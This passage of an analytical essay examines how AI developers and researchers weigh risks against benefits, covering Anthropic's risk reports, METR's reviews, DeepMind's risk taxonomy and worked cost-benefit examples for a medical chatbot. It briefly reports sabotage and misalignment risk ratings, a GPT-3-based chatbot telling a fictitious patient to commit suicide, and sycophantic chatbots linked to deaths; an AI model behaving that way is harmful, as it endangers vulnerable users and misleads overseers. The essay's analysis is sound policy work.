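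The company acknowledges that the section on benefits is thin. It says that the determination doesn't depend much on the benefits while the risks are low, but that the section may become more "load-bearing" if the risks rise, and may then go into more detail. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a small risk needs only a small benefit to justify it. But it makes the determination depend almost entirely on the risk ratings, and the people who wrote those ratings believe that their company does a great deal of good.

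### The August determination

By August, one of those ratings had gone up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than sixty pages to misalignment in high-stakes settings, the company's new name for the danger it called sabotage in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a slightly different explanation from the company's report, which is that the company's argument pointed to a very low risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. The two accounts are compatible, since the incidents may have made the company less certain.

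According to Mowshowitz, the company again concluded that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. The list of benefits had grown and now included delaying and limiting the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model, refusing to let customers use its models for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, supporting safety laws, and publishing embarrassing facts about itself.

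A higher risk and an unchanged verdict can both be right if the benefits were already much larger than the risks, or if they have grown since. Readers can't tell from verbal ratings whether either is true. Suppose that "very low" meant a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe and "low" meant 1 in 1,000. The expected harm from misalignment would then be ten times what it was in February. If the benefits hadn't changed, the verdict could stand only if they were more than ten times the expected harm in February. If the risk rose by much less, the benefits could have been much smaller too. The company could help by saying how high the risk would have to be for its work to fail the test.

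The August report puts one biological risk in dollar terms, so it can be compared with an economic gain. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the report says that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. The benefits that Mowshowitz lists are policies and good conduct, which have no comparable figure.

The two reports give conflicting evidence about whether the company's judgment was distorted. A company blinded by the good it believes it does would probably not have raised its own rating when its main argument still supported the lower one. Mowshowitz was also impressed by how many of its mistakes the company disclosed. But raising the rating had no visible effect on the determination, so the company had little reason to resist it. A case where an honest rating could change the determination would be a harder test.

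Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic can pass such a test, and writes of the favourable determination, "They would think that. Obviously they cannot be objective about this." Mowshowitz sees both sides of the argument and thinks several of the claimed benefits have some merit, though they fall well short of what people had hoped for from Anthropic. Mowshowitz is harsher about acceleration, which the August report again treats as a side effect of the company's work, and suggests that Anthropic think more about whether to cause it at all.

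### A developer's interest in the answer

The affect heuristic can mislead even a disinterested judge, and Anthropic stands to gain a great deal. According to its *Public Benefit Report* page, its status as a public benefit corporation requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the benefit to the wider public. The Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company, while preparing to sell shares to the public in October 2026, told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and also presented the sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. If even raising money counts as reducing risk, almost any profitable decision could pass the company's test.

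A conflict of interest doesn't make a conclusion false, and Anthropic knows more about its models than anyone else does, as DeepMind did in 2021. The usual remedy is to have someone without the same interest check the work, and the policy does provide for outside reviewers, who must have no financial stake in the company. They are meant to assess whether a report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, say whether they disagree with its key claims, and suggest how the company could reduce the risks further. They could dispute the determination by disagreeing with a key claim, but the list of tasks doesn't mention benefits. A full outside review is also required only in limited circumstances, such as when the company has removed important information from a report about an exceptionally capable model. Williams and Freund say Anthropic will be "grading its own homework"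 in all other cases.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both reports. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low in February, but found the company's evidence inadequate to show this. That evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 members of staff. One crucial question was whether Claude could soon replace a junior researcher, and the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the results to help rule a higher level of risk in or out, and some of the wording suggested that the model was not expected to have the abilities in question. Anthropic then asked the five people whose first answers had implied a higher risk to clarify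 them. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in its conversations with them, but thought that the procedure could bias the answers towards lower risk.

All of this happened without anyone needing to mention a benefit. Staff know that a worrying answer might hurt their employer, whether or not the report has a section on benefits. METR's criticisms suggest that better questions, more respondents and an outside reader improve a risk rating more than removing the benefits from the document does. When METR raised these problems, the company was expected to correct its description of the survey, because one of the 16 people surveyed had never directly answered the question.

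METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight" and say that they based it only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of either review, but it allowed both and removed nothing from them. Neither review covers the benefits or the determination. The outside reviews have therefore examined only the risks, the half of the comparison for which the company publishes the most evidence, while comments on the few pages about benefits have come from volunteers like Mowshowitz.

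Reviewers of the benefits would need different skills. METR's staff know how to test whether a model can do a researcher's job. Economists and historians of technology would be needed to judge whether Anthropic's example has made other developers more careful, or whether its success has made them hurry. They would have to ask what the industry would look like without Anthropic, which no experiment can test. They could still check simpler claims, such as whether other companies adopted the safety methods that Anthropic takes credit for.

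Anthropic has also begun to publish a separate annual account of its benefits. In the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gives much more concrete examples than the February Risk Report does. The World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. People defending computer systems have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. This looks like the companion study that Weidinger and colleagues asked for, though the company that profits from the models wrote it.

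The two documents don't cover the same ground, however. The first includes the benefit of a skill that finds 33,000 flaws for defenders. The same skill can also find them for attackers, but the second has no matching entry for this risk, because cyberattacks are not among the main categories of catastrophe in the Risk Reports.

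## How a list of risks feeds an overall assessment of social impact

Comparing a risk with a benefit requires an estimate of each for the same model, people and period. DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy contains no such estimates, but it can be a starting point for making them. Whether separate studies of risks and benefits can be combined later depends largely on how much work it takes to turn an entry in the taxonomy into a usable estimate.

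### The 21 entries

Weidinger and colleagues group the risks mainly by how the harm comes about. The table shows how many risks in each area they marked as observed and how many as anticipated.

| Area | How the harm arises | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or offensive language from its training text | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or infers true information that is private or dangerous | 1 | 2 |
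| Misinformation harms | The model gives false or poor information | 3 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | People deliberately use the model to do harm | 0 | 4 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People trust a conversational program too much or treat it as human | 1 | 2 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications change jobs, use energy and benefit some groups more than others | 2 | 2 |

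Most entries begin with an invented exchange. In the one on medical and legal information, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision. The model attributes these to a hangover, although they are symptoms of an aneurysm and need emergency care. Weidinger and colleagues then explain that leaving out critical facts is part of the problem, as well as stating false ones. They also describe a real case in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and it replied "I think you should". Later in the report, they list ways to reduce the risks, from better datasets to product design and regulation.

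Researchers still have to find out how likely an anticipated risk is and when it matters. The labels also go out of date. When Weidinger and colleagues finished their work in the summer of 2021, all four malicious uses were still anticipated. Five years later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, reported that criminals had used AI systems to assist in cyberattacks. In the 2022 conference version, Weidinger and colleagues kept the 21 risks and six areas but renamed some areas.

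To make an overall judgment, a reader would also need to know how likely and how severe each harm is, how many people it affects and how the risks interact. Weidinger and colleagues knew that much of this was missing, and they called for new measurement tools because researchers did not usually test language models for many of these risks.

They do discuss some interactions in words. For example, they suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would rely on it more. Suppose users ask each model 1,000 questions. The worse model gives 500 wrong answers, but if users act on only 1% of them, 5 can do damage. The better model gives 10 wrong answers, and if users act on 90% of them, 9 can do damage. So the size of a misinformation risk depends on overreliance, which is listed in a different area of the taxonomy.

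### From an entry to an estimate

According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), a taxonomy can help assessors think of specific hazards, as can catalogues from particular fields and records of past incidents. Listing every possible harm is impractical, so assessors have to choose which ones to include. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that researchers have used for nine models of cyber risk. The researchers pick representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of events, establish what would happen without AI, estimate each step, and combine the estimates. The same method works for poor medical information. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

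Poor medical information can mean anything from a slightly wrong dose to a missed stroke, so the assessor first needs a specific scenario. For example, a person with a medical emergency asks a public chatbot whether to seek help, is told it can wait, and waits. The assessor then identifies who would be harmed. This is usually the user, but it may be a child whose parent asked the question. People whose language the model handles badly may also get worse advice. If error rates differ much between groups, the assessor needs a separate estimate for each.

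To estimate the likelihood, the assessor follows the scenario step by step. Suppose 100,000 people with an emergency ask the chatbot in a year, and it tells 20% of them, or 20,000, to wait. Of those, 30%, or 6,000, stay at home when they would otherwise have sought help. If 5% of these delays cause lasting harm, the chatbot harms 300 people. To estimate severity, the assessor also has to find out what happens to them. If they lose two years of healthy life on average, the total loss is 600 years.

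These inputs require different kinds of research. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three layers of evaluation: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and its effects on wider systems such as the economy. It reports that most safety evaluation took place in the first layer. In the example, testers need only the model and some test cases to measure the 20%. They need human participants to measure the 30%, and Ziosi and colleagues report that evaluations with representative numbers of participants are still uncommon. The 20% may therefore be the only input anyone has measured.

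The next step is to subtract the effect of mitigations. Suppose the developer adds a safeguard that directs anyone who mentions certain symptoms to the emergency services, and it corrects 60% of the bad advice. The chatbot then tells 8,000 people to wait instead of 20,000, and 120 suffer lasting harm instead of 300. An assessor can easily subtract too much. If the safeguard was already running when testers measured the 20%, that figure already includes its effect. Many mitigations in the 2021 taxonomy were also proposals, which reduce harm only once somebody adopts them.

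The assessor then has to check for overlap. Someone who stays at home with a stroke may have received false information, poor medical advice and a reply so human that they trusted it too much, which are three separate entries in the list. Suppose one team attributes 120 cases of lasting harm to bad medical advice, another attributes 70 to overreliance, and 50 people appear in both counts. The total is 120 + 70 − 50 = 140, but a reader who added the two reports would get 190. Listing a case under every cause is useful when looking for remedies, since removing any one of the causes might have prevented it, but a total should count each person once.

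Finally, the assessor should pass on a range. Suppose that each of the four inputs behind the figure of 120 could be half or double the best guess. If the errors are independent, they are unlikely all to be in the same direction, and the result is uncertain by a factor of about 2^√4, or 4, which gives a range of 30 to 480. The range should be wider if the same optimistic person guessed all four inputs. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, and they point out that risk management standards don't require a single score.

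### The matching benefit

Access to medical information is the benefit that corresponds most closely to this harm, and the same procedure works for it. In the matching scenario, a person with an emergency would have stayed at home but seeks help because the chatbot advises it. Both columns below assume that the safeguard is on.

| Step | Harm from poor information | Benefit from access to information |
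|---|---|---|
| People with an emergency who ask | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| What the chatbot advises | 8,000 can wait | 92,000 should seek help |
| People who change their plans as a result | 30%, or 2,400 | 6%, or 5,520 |
| People for whom this makes the difference between lasting harm and none | 5%, or 120 | 5%, or 276 |
| Range | 30 to 480 | 83 to 917 |

The range for the benefit is slightly narrower in proportion because only three of its inputs could double. The chatbot already gives good advice to 92% of the people who ask, so that share cannot double.

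The harm and benefit columns share two inputs, the number of people with emergencies who ask the chatbot and the share of delays that cause lasting harm. Doubling either input doubles both the harm and the benefit, so the benefit stays 2.3 times as large as the harm. Someone who received only the two ranges would miss this and might compare the highest harm, 480, with the lowest benefit, 83, and worry that the chatbot does nearly six times as much harm as good. The share of bad advice and the shares of people who act on each kind of advice could reverse the result, so those are the inputs to study further.

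Two separate teams could produce this table if they agreed on the scenario and provided their inputs as well as their results. If they publish only totals, readers can't work out which inputs the totals share. The 6% is also invented, and a real figure would have to come from a trial. Bean and colleagues found that chatbot users did no better than people who used their ordinary methods. If the true figure were zero, the whole right-hand column would be zero too.

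The table leaves out benefits of access other than avoiding lasting harm, such as understanding a lab result better or worrying less. It also leaves out some harms, such as those to the people the chatbot will send to hospital when nothing is seriously wrong with them.

### Counting entries

Counting the entries on each side is a poor way to compare risks with benefits, because the number of entries depends mostly on who drew up the list. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), a collection at MIT now contains 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. DeepMind listed 21, but the difference doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI has become. Even a single list can give different counts, depending on which level of category is counted. A taxonomy from the organisation Eticas has 10 high-level risks, 21 subgroups and 70 smaller categories.

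Percentages can mislead in the same way. *Responsible AI* (2026) presents a taxonomy of benefits and a taxonomy of risks, and measures each category by its share of "codes", the labels researchers attach to findings or passages in the material they review. Operational benefits, such as automating a process, make up 38% of the benefit codes, and technical risks make up 32% of the risk codes. These shares show how much attention a subject received, not how large the benefit or harm is, because one code might stand for a slightly faster invoice and another for a leak of patients' records.

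That taxonomy also counts competitive advantage as a benefit, which it is for a company deciding whether to adopt AI. But if a company gains $10 million in sales from AI and its rivals lose $8 million as a result, sellers as a group gain only $2 million. Anyone who wants to use a company's list of benefits to assess social impact first has to subtract the gains that came at others' expense.

A third mistake is to compare harms that have already happened with benefits that people only hope for. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, came close to this in *AI's potential futures*, a summary of its work on AI's future. It introduces ten risks as "present today", while its ten benefits are mostly things that AI could or may do. One is economic growth. In the cautious forecasts it cites, AI adds between 1% and 7% to global GDP by 2033, while in the most speculative one GDP grows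 tenfold over several decades. A developer can just as easily make the reverse mistake, by counting the minutes that a chatbot saves today and dismissing the risk of catastrophe because none has happened yet. If researchers also applied DeepMind's two labels to benefits, readers could compare observed harms with observed benefits, and forecast harms with forecast benefits.

### Adding up unlike risks

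Even the risks alone are hard to add up. Ziosi and colleagues treat this as an open problem in overall risk acceptance, the judgment of whether a system's combined risks are acceptable. Advanced AI could cause economic losses through cyberattacks, deaths through weapons, a gradual loss of public trust, and violations of rights such as privacy. Some of these harms are much easier to measure than others, and they can make each other worse. In their safety frameworks, AI developers mostly judge one risk at a time, and they often omit any rule for judging the total or leave it implicit.

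The simplest rule in traditional risk management is a weighted sum, in which each risk gets a score and a weight:

total risk = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Suppose one model scores 2 out of 10 for cyberattacks, 3 for privacy and 9 for biological weapons, while another scores 5 for each. With equal weights, the first model totals 14 and the second 15, so the first seems safer. Many people would disagree because of its score for biological weapons. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. If it should, the assessor has to check each risk against its own limit before adding the scores.

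Another traditional rule, "globally at least equivalent", permits a new risk if the same system reduces other risks by at least as much. Under this rule, a safety assessment would include part of a chatbot's benefit, because the 276 people who avoid lasting harm count as a reduction in risk and outnumber the 120 who suffer it. But the rule excludes benefits unrelated to safety, such as shorter consultations. It also ignores who gains and who loses, unless a separate condition is added to protect the losers.

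The choice of standard affects whether an assessment includes benefits. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety guide, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues mainly follow the safety guide, which suits their subject. Even the broader definition would not solve the problem, because an organisation's objectives may have little to do with what is good for everyone else.

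### Work on benefits since 2021

DeepMind's later work did not add an assessment of benefits. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues built a repository of existing safety evaluations and looked for gaps in it, but their framework is for evaluating risks. Its three layers would work equally well for benefits, since a medical chatbot helps people only if it gives good advice, they follow it, and a clinic has room for them.

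In August 2023, the OECD began a survey on 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions, described in its *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). The resulting policy paper, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, narrows the list to ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The equal numbers don't show how the benefits and risks balance overall.

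Some of the benefits and risks on the OECD's lists match. Better healthcare is listed as a benefit, and incorrect diagnoses are listed among the risks as an example of failures in critical systems. Inequality appears on both lists because it could fall or rise, depending on who shares in the gains. But other risks, such as competition between developers and the opacity of AI systems, are mainly causes of harm. The OECD says that opacity can make many of the other risks worse, so an assessor who added a separate amount for it would probably count some harms twice. The lists are useful for checking an assessment for omissions, but they don't give the sizes of matching benefits and risks, which an assessor would need to compare them.

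The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a more serious attempt to study benefits and risks together. It covers seven domains, from economics to human rights. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Reports, also co-chairs the panel, so people who study the risks of advanced AI are now helping to assess its benefits too. But the report's figures for benefits and risks measure very different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other. For example, the panel notes that over 3 million researchers use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. It also notes that chatbots which echo users' beliefs have been linked to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

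According to the panel, AI reduces the time healthcare workers spend on documentation, and about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concern health or wellness. The one-in-four figure could help with the first row of the table above, but someone would still have to find out how many of those conversations involve an emergency. The panel says it does not aim to cover every opportunity and risk. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

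Comparable estimates are easier to make for a single project. *The Agentic Automation Canvas* (Lobentanzer, 2026) presents a form that the users and developers of an AI agent fill in together, ideally before development starts. They enter expected benefits of five types (time, quality, risk reduction, new abilities and cost), each with a baseline, an expected value and the assumptions behind it. They also enter risks in six categories (technical, data, compliance, operational, ethical and adoption), each with ratings for likelihood and impact and a mitigation plan. The form has them consider benefits and risks together because a risk might cancel a benefit. Poor data, for instance, might cancel an expected gain in quality.

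The form subtracts the time people spend supervising the agent. If an agent drafts 1,000 letters a month for a clinic and saves 6 minutes on each, but a nurse spends 2 minutes checking each one, the net saving is 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours. The form adds up the benefits across tasks into headline figures. But it lists risks one at a time, rated from low to critical, so a manager might see "67 hours saved" at the top and have to look further down to find a small chance of a fatal mistake. The form also depends on users and developers remembering to include people outside the project.

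The benefit studies that Weidinger and colleagues asked for exist only in part, as broad lists of benefits and scattered trials of particular products. Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* reports that the OECD found most governments also lack processes for "holistic measurement" of what their own use of AI achieves, including potential harms.

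### Combining both sides without a common scale

Money is the usual common scale, but people can often compare options without a common scale. The easiest method is a table with a row for each kind of harm or benefit and a column for each option, similar to the one that drug regulators use. In the chatbot example, adding the safeguard reduces the number of people harmed from 300 to 120 and raises the number helped from 240 to 276. Because both rows improve, nobody has to decide how a person helped compares with a person harmed.

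A third row may complicate the choice. Suppose the safeguard also causes 30,000 needless visits to emergency departments. With the safeguard, 216 more people avoid lasting harm than without it, so there are about 139 needless visits for each person spared. The table doesn't show whether that is acceptable, but it presents the question in terms a doctor, a patient or a minister can understand.

If there are too many rows to compare by eye, *multi-criteria scoring* can help. Decision-makers score each option on every criterion, say from 0 to 100, then multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add up the results. Suppose that releasing a chatbot to everyone scores 40 for safety and 90 for access, while releasing it only to clinicians scores 80 and 30. If safety and access have equal weight, releasing it to everyone scores higher, by 65 to 55. If safety has 70% of the weight, releasing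 it only to clinicians scores higher, also by 65 to 55. The two options tie when safety has 60% of the weight, so people who disagree about the exact weights may still agree on the choice if they all give safety more than 60%, or all give it less.

The scores need as much care as the weights. A weight is meaningful only if everyone knows what scores of 0 and 100 stand for, since the same weight on safety implies something different if the worst option kills thousands of patients rather than one. Adding the scores also lets good access make up for any amount of danger, so someone who believes in fixed limits would have to remove the options that exceed them before scoring the rest.

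Public deliberation involves people who will be affected by the decision. Organisers typically recruit a varied group, give its members time to study the evidence and question experts, and ask them for a recommendation. They could also ask the group to set the weights for multi-criteria scoring. Weidinger and colleagues favoured broad participation but recognised that someone would have to choose whose views count for a particular product. For a medical chatbot, the group might include people without a doctor and people harmed by bad advice, and the outcome could depend on how many of each took part.

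The experiments on risk perception suggest that a group like this can also be swayed by whether it hears about harms or benefits first. Organisers could test for this by giving two groups the evidence in opposite orders and comparing their recommendations. The groups would still need estimates of harm and benefit for the same chatbot. If the members got a DeepMind-style list of risks and a company's list of success stories, they could finish deliberating without knowing how many people the chatbot helps or harms.

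## What a full cost-benefit analysis would also require

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues said they would not perform a full cost-benefit analysis, and their taxonomy would have been only a small part of one. An assessor who knew that a medical chatbot prevents lasting harm to 276 people and causes it to 120 would still need to know what people would do without the chatbot, whose gains and losses count, and how much each is worth. The assessor would also have to decide how to treat harms that are distant, very unlikely or permanent.

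### The formula

An analyst can combine all this in one sum:

net value = Σ *p* × *w* × (*G* − *L*) ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ

*G* is what a person gains from a decision and *L* is what that person loses, both measured in money and compared with the baseline. Because the outcome is uncertain, the analyst estimates the gains and losses in several scenarios and multiplies each result by the scenario's probability, *p*. The distributional weight, *w*, makes a gain or loss count for more or less depending on whom it affects. The number of years until the effect occurs is *t*, and the discount rate, *r*, makes later effects count for less. Σ is the sum over every person, year and scenario. The decision passes if the total is positive.

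A cost-benefit analysis applies to a particular decision, such as releasing one model for a year, not to language models in general. The analyst also has to repeat it for each alternative, because a full release could do more good than harm and still be worse than releasing the model only to doctors.

Suppose a developer can either release a chatbot for a year or hold it back. (All the figures are invented.) Ten million people would use it, and each would gain $20. Without it, they would use web search and gain $8 each. The release therefore adds $12 per person, or $120 million. The chatbot's bad advice would seriously harm 50 people, but web search would seriously harm 20, so the release adds 30 serious harms. At $2 million each, these harms cost $60 million. With every weight set to 1 and no discounting within the year, the net value is $60 million, so the chatbot passes.

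This leaves out the developer's revenue and costs. If each user paid $5, $50 million would move from the users to the developer, and the total would stay the same. But staff and electricity are real costs, and if they came to $70 million, the chatbot would fail the cost-benefit test.

### Marginal risk and marginal benefit

The 30 harms added to the baseline are the chatbot's marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. It examines how much such models add to the misuse that closed models and older technologies already make possible.

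One proposed framework for assessing the risks of open models has six steps. To assess phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords, an assessor would first describe who might misuse the model and how. The next two steps are to establish how much phishing already happens and how well spam filters and laws deal with it. The assessor then looks for evidence of what open models add to the existing risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

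Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The missing steps help explain why researchers disagreed so much. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but this is less alarming because the internet already contains such information. In their own preliminary analysis, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person. The judgment about software flaws dates from early 2024, before people used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws, so an assessor would have to make it again today.

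The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer choosing between publishing a model's weights and offering the model only through its own servers should compare the two with each other, not just with web search. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that server-only access is safe, since people get around its safeguards too.

They acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits and ignores the opportunity cost of holding a model back. Comparing the two would require subtracting the benefits of existing tools as well as their risks. In the invented example, an analyst who subtracted web search's harms from the chatbot's, but credited the chatbot with the whole $20 per user, would get a net value of $140 million. An analyst who subtracted web search's benefits but not its harms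 would get $20 million.

Kapoor and colleagues assess risks more strictly than benefits. They describe several benefits of open models, such as faster science and more competition, and give reasons why some may be smaller than they seem. But their six-step test covers only risks. A similar test for benefits would include estimating, for example, how much of the science would have happened without open models.

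### What people gain from language models

The $20 would have to come from a study of benefits. Economists often measure benefits by *consumer surplus*, the value of a product to its users minus what they pay for it. This measure suits chatbots because most people use them for free, so sales figures leave out most of their value.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated the surplus in *What is Generative AI Worth?* by asking 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share of people who refused each amount to estimate how much compensation users would need. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that this compensation is already net of the price, because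 people who give up a product also stop paying for it.

The average came to $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplied by 12 months and about 115 million adult users, that gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for four leading companies.

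The median in March 2026 was only about $11, so half of the users would have given up every chatbot for a month for about that much or less. The average is much higher because a minority values the tools very highly. About 12% of the respondents refused even $500. The researchers capped values at $500, so these people contribute roughly 0.12 × $500 = $60 to the average, about half of it. If each of them had needed $1,000 and the cap had not applied, the average would be about $185 and the yearly total about $255 billion. The total therefore depends heavily on a minority's answers to a question about hypothetical payments.

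An analyst could not just replace the $20 with $124.50 a month, because the survey asked about losing every AI tool. Most users who lost one model would switch to another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People who used several tools did not value them significantly more either, which may mean that one tool is a good substitute for another. A user who values all chatbots together at $124.50 a month might lose only $1 a month in value if one of them disappeared, which is the $12 a year in the example.

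The estimate also leaves out companies' profits and effects on other people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention addiction, the loss or gain of expertise, and changes in the pace of scientific discovery. Some of the value may also cancel out between users. A jobseeker may need a chatbot to write applications mainly because the other applicants have one, and if they all lost it, none would be at a disadvantage. Users also can't account for harm they don't know about. The chatbot users in Bean and colleagues' trial did no better than the control group, but they might still have wanted compensation for giving the chatbot up.

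Workplace trials measure performance directly. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that call centre staff became about 14% more productive with an AI assistant. In an earlier experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task almost 56% faster. But in a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks in their own software projects when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. These tools are out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. METR's result is still a good reason not to rely only on users' reports.

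Turning such a result into a benefit takes several more steps. PreA, the chatbot that took patients' histories, shortened consultations by 1.27 minutes on average. If a specialist's time costs $2 a minute, the saving is worth about $2.50 per patient, provided the specialist does something useful with the time. The analyst also has to subtract the cost of running PreA. Trials in one workplace can't show whether customers pay less or whether employees elsewhere lose their jobs. An analyst who added productivity gains to consumer surplus would probably count some benefits twice, because nearly half of the people in the March survey used AI for work and may have included the value of that use in their answers.

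Usage studies help identify the benefits that an analyst should value. In the March survey, 83% of users sought information, 55% practical guidance and 54% help with writing. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* reports that most ChatGPT messages have nothing to do with work, so an analysis limited to companies would miss a great deal. Among more than 200,000 US households whose browsing was tracked from 2021 to 2024, younger and richer households adopted generative AI faster, and the gap was growing. However, the amount of use doesn't measure its value, since one question that saves a user's life is worth more than forty asked out of boredom.

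### Prices, discount rates and weights

A risk study could supply the 30 added harms, but not the $2 million cost of each. For deaths, government agencies use the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million, in 2025 terms. The value reflects what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. Economists infer such amounts from evidence such as the extra wages people accept for dangerous work. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and the department raises it as prices and incomes rise.

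If all 30 added harms in the example were deaths, they would cost $426 million at this value, and the chatbot's costs would exceed its benefits by $306 million. The price chosen for a harm can matter as much as the number of harms. Agencies sometimes change a price for reasons unrelated to risk. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at twice the adult rate. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026, citing legal problems and fairness.

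The analyst also needs a rule about whose gains and losses count. If the ten million users lived in one country and the 30 people harmed lived in others, an analysis limited to that country would record a gain of $120 million and no harm. US agencies follow Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on regulatory analysis. A 2023 draft revision included more on the geographic scope of an analysis than the 2003 version, according to a comparison by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023).

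Discounting matters most for harms in the distant future. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion in 50 years, its present value is $228 billion at a discount rate of 3%, but only $34 billion at 7%. One argument for discounting is that money invested today will grow, so society needs to set aside less than $1 trillion now to cover that loss. Another is that people in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. Neither argument implies that a death 50 years from now is less bad than a death today, but analysts who convert deaths into money usually discount them too.

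Official US discount rates have changed repeatedly. They moved from 10% to 7% and 3%, according to Cordes (2026) in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. The 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and introduced long-term default rates that fell gradually from 2.0% to 1.1% for effects after 2163, according to the National Law Review. It took effect for new proposals in March 2024. In February 2025, the Office of Management and Budget rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes. Analyses of the same chatbot from 2024 and 2026 could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

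Distributional weights account for the fact that an extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If the people the chatbot harms have half the income of its users, an analyst might count their losses double. The harms would then count as $120 million instead of $60 million, and the net value would be zero. An analyst could instead double the losses because the people harmed never agreed to the risk. Either way, it is better to publish both the weighted and unweighted totals.

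### A small chance of catastrophe

So far the example has included only ordinary harms. Suppose that releasing the chatbot also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance, over the year, of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, which lowers the net value from +$60 million to −$40 million. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10 million and the net value is +$50 million. The break-even chance is $60 million ÷ $1 trillion, or about 1 in 17,000.

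| Input | Figure in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Options and baseline | Release or hold back; users turn to web search | The decision-maker's choice of options, and evidence about what users would do |
| Gain per user | $20, against $8 | Benefit study |
| Serious harms | 50, against 20 | Risk study |
| Cost of a serious harm | $2 million | Value choice, informed by surveys and wages |
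| Weight on harms | 1 or 2 | Value choice |
| Added chance of catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 | Risk study, relying largely on judgment |
| Cost of catastrophe | $1 trillion | Partly a forecast, partly a value choice |
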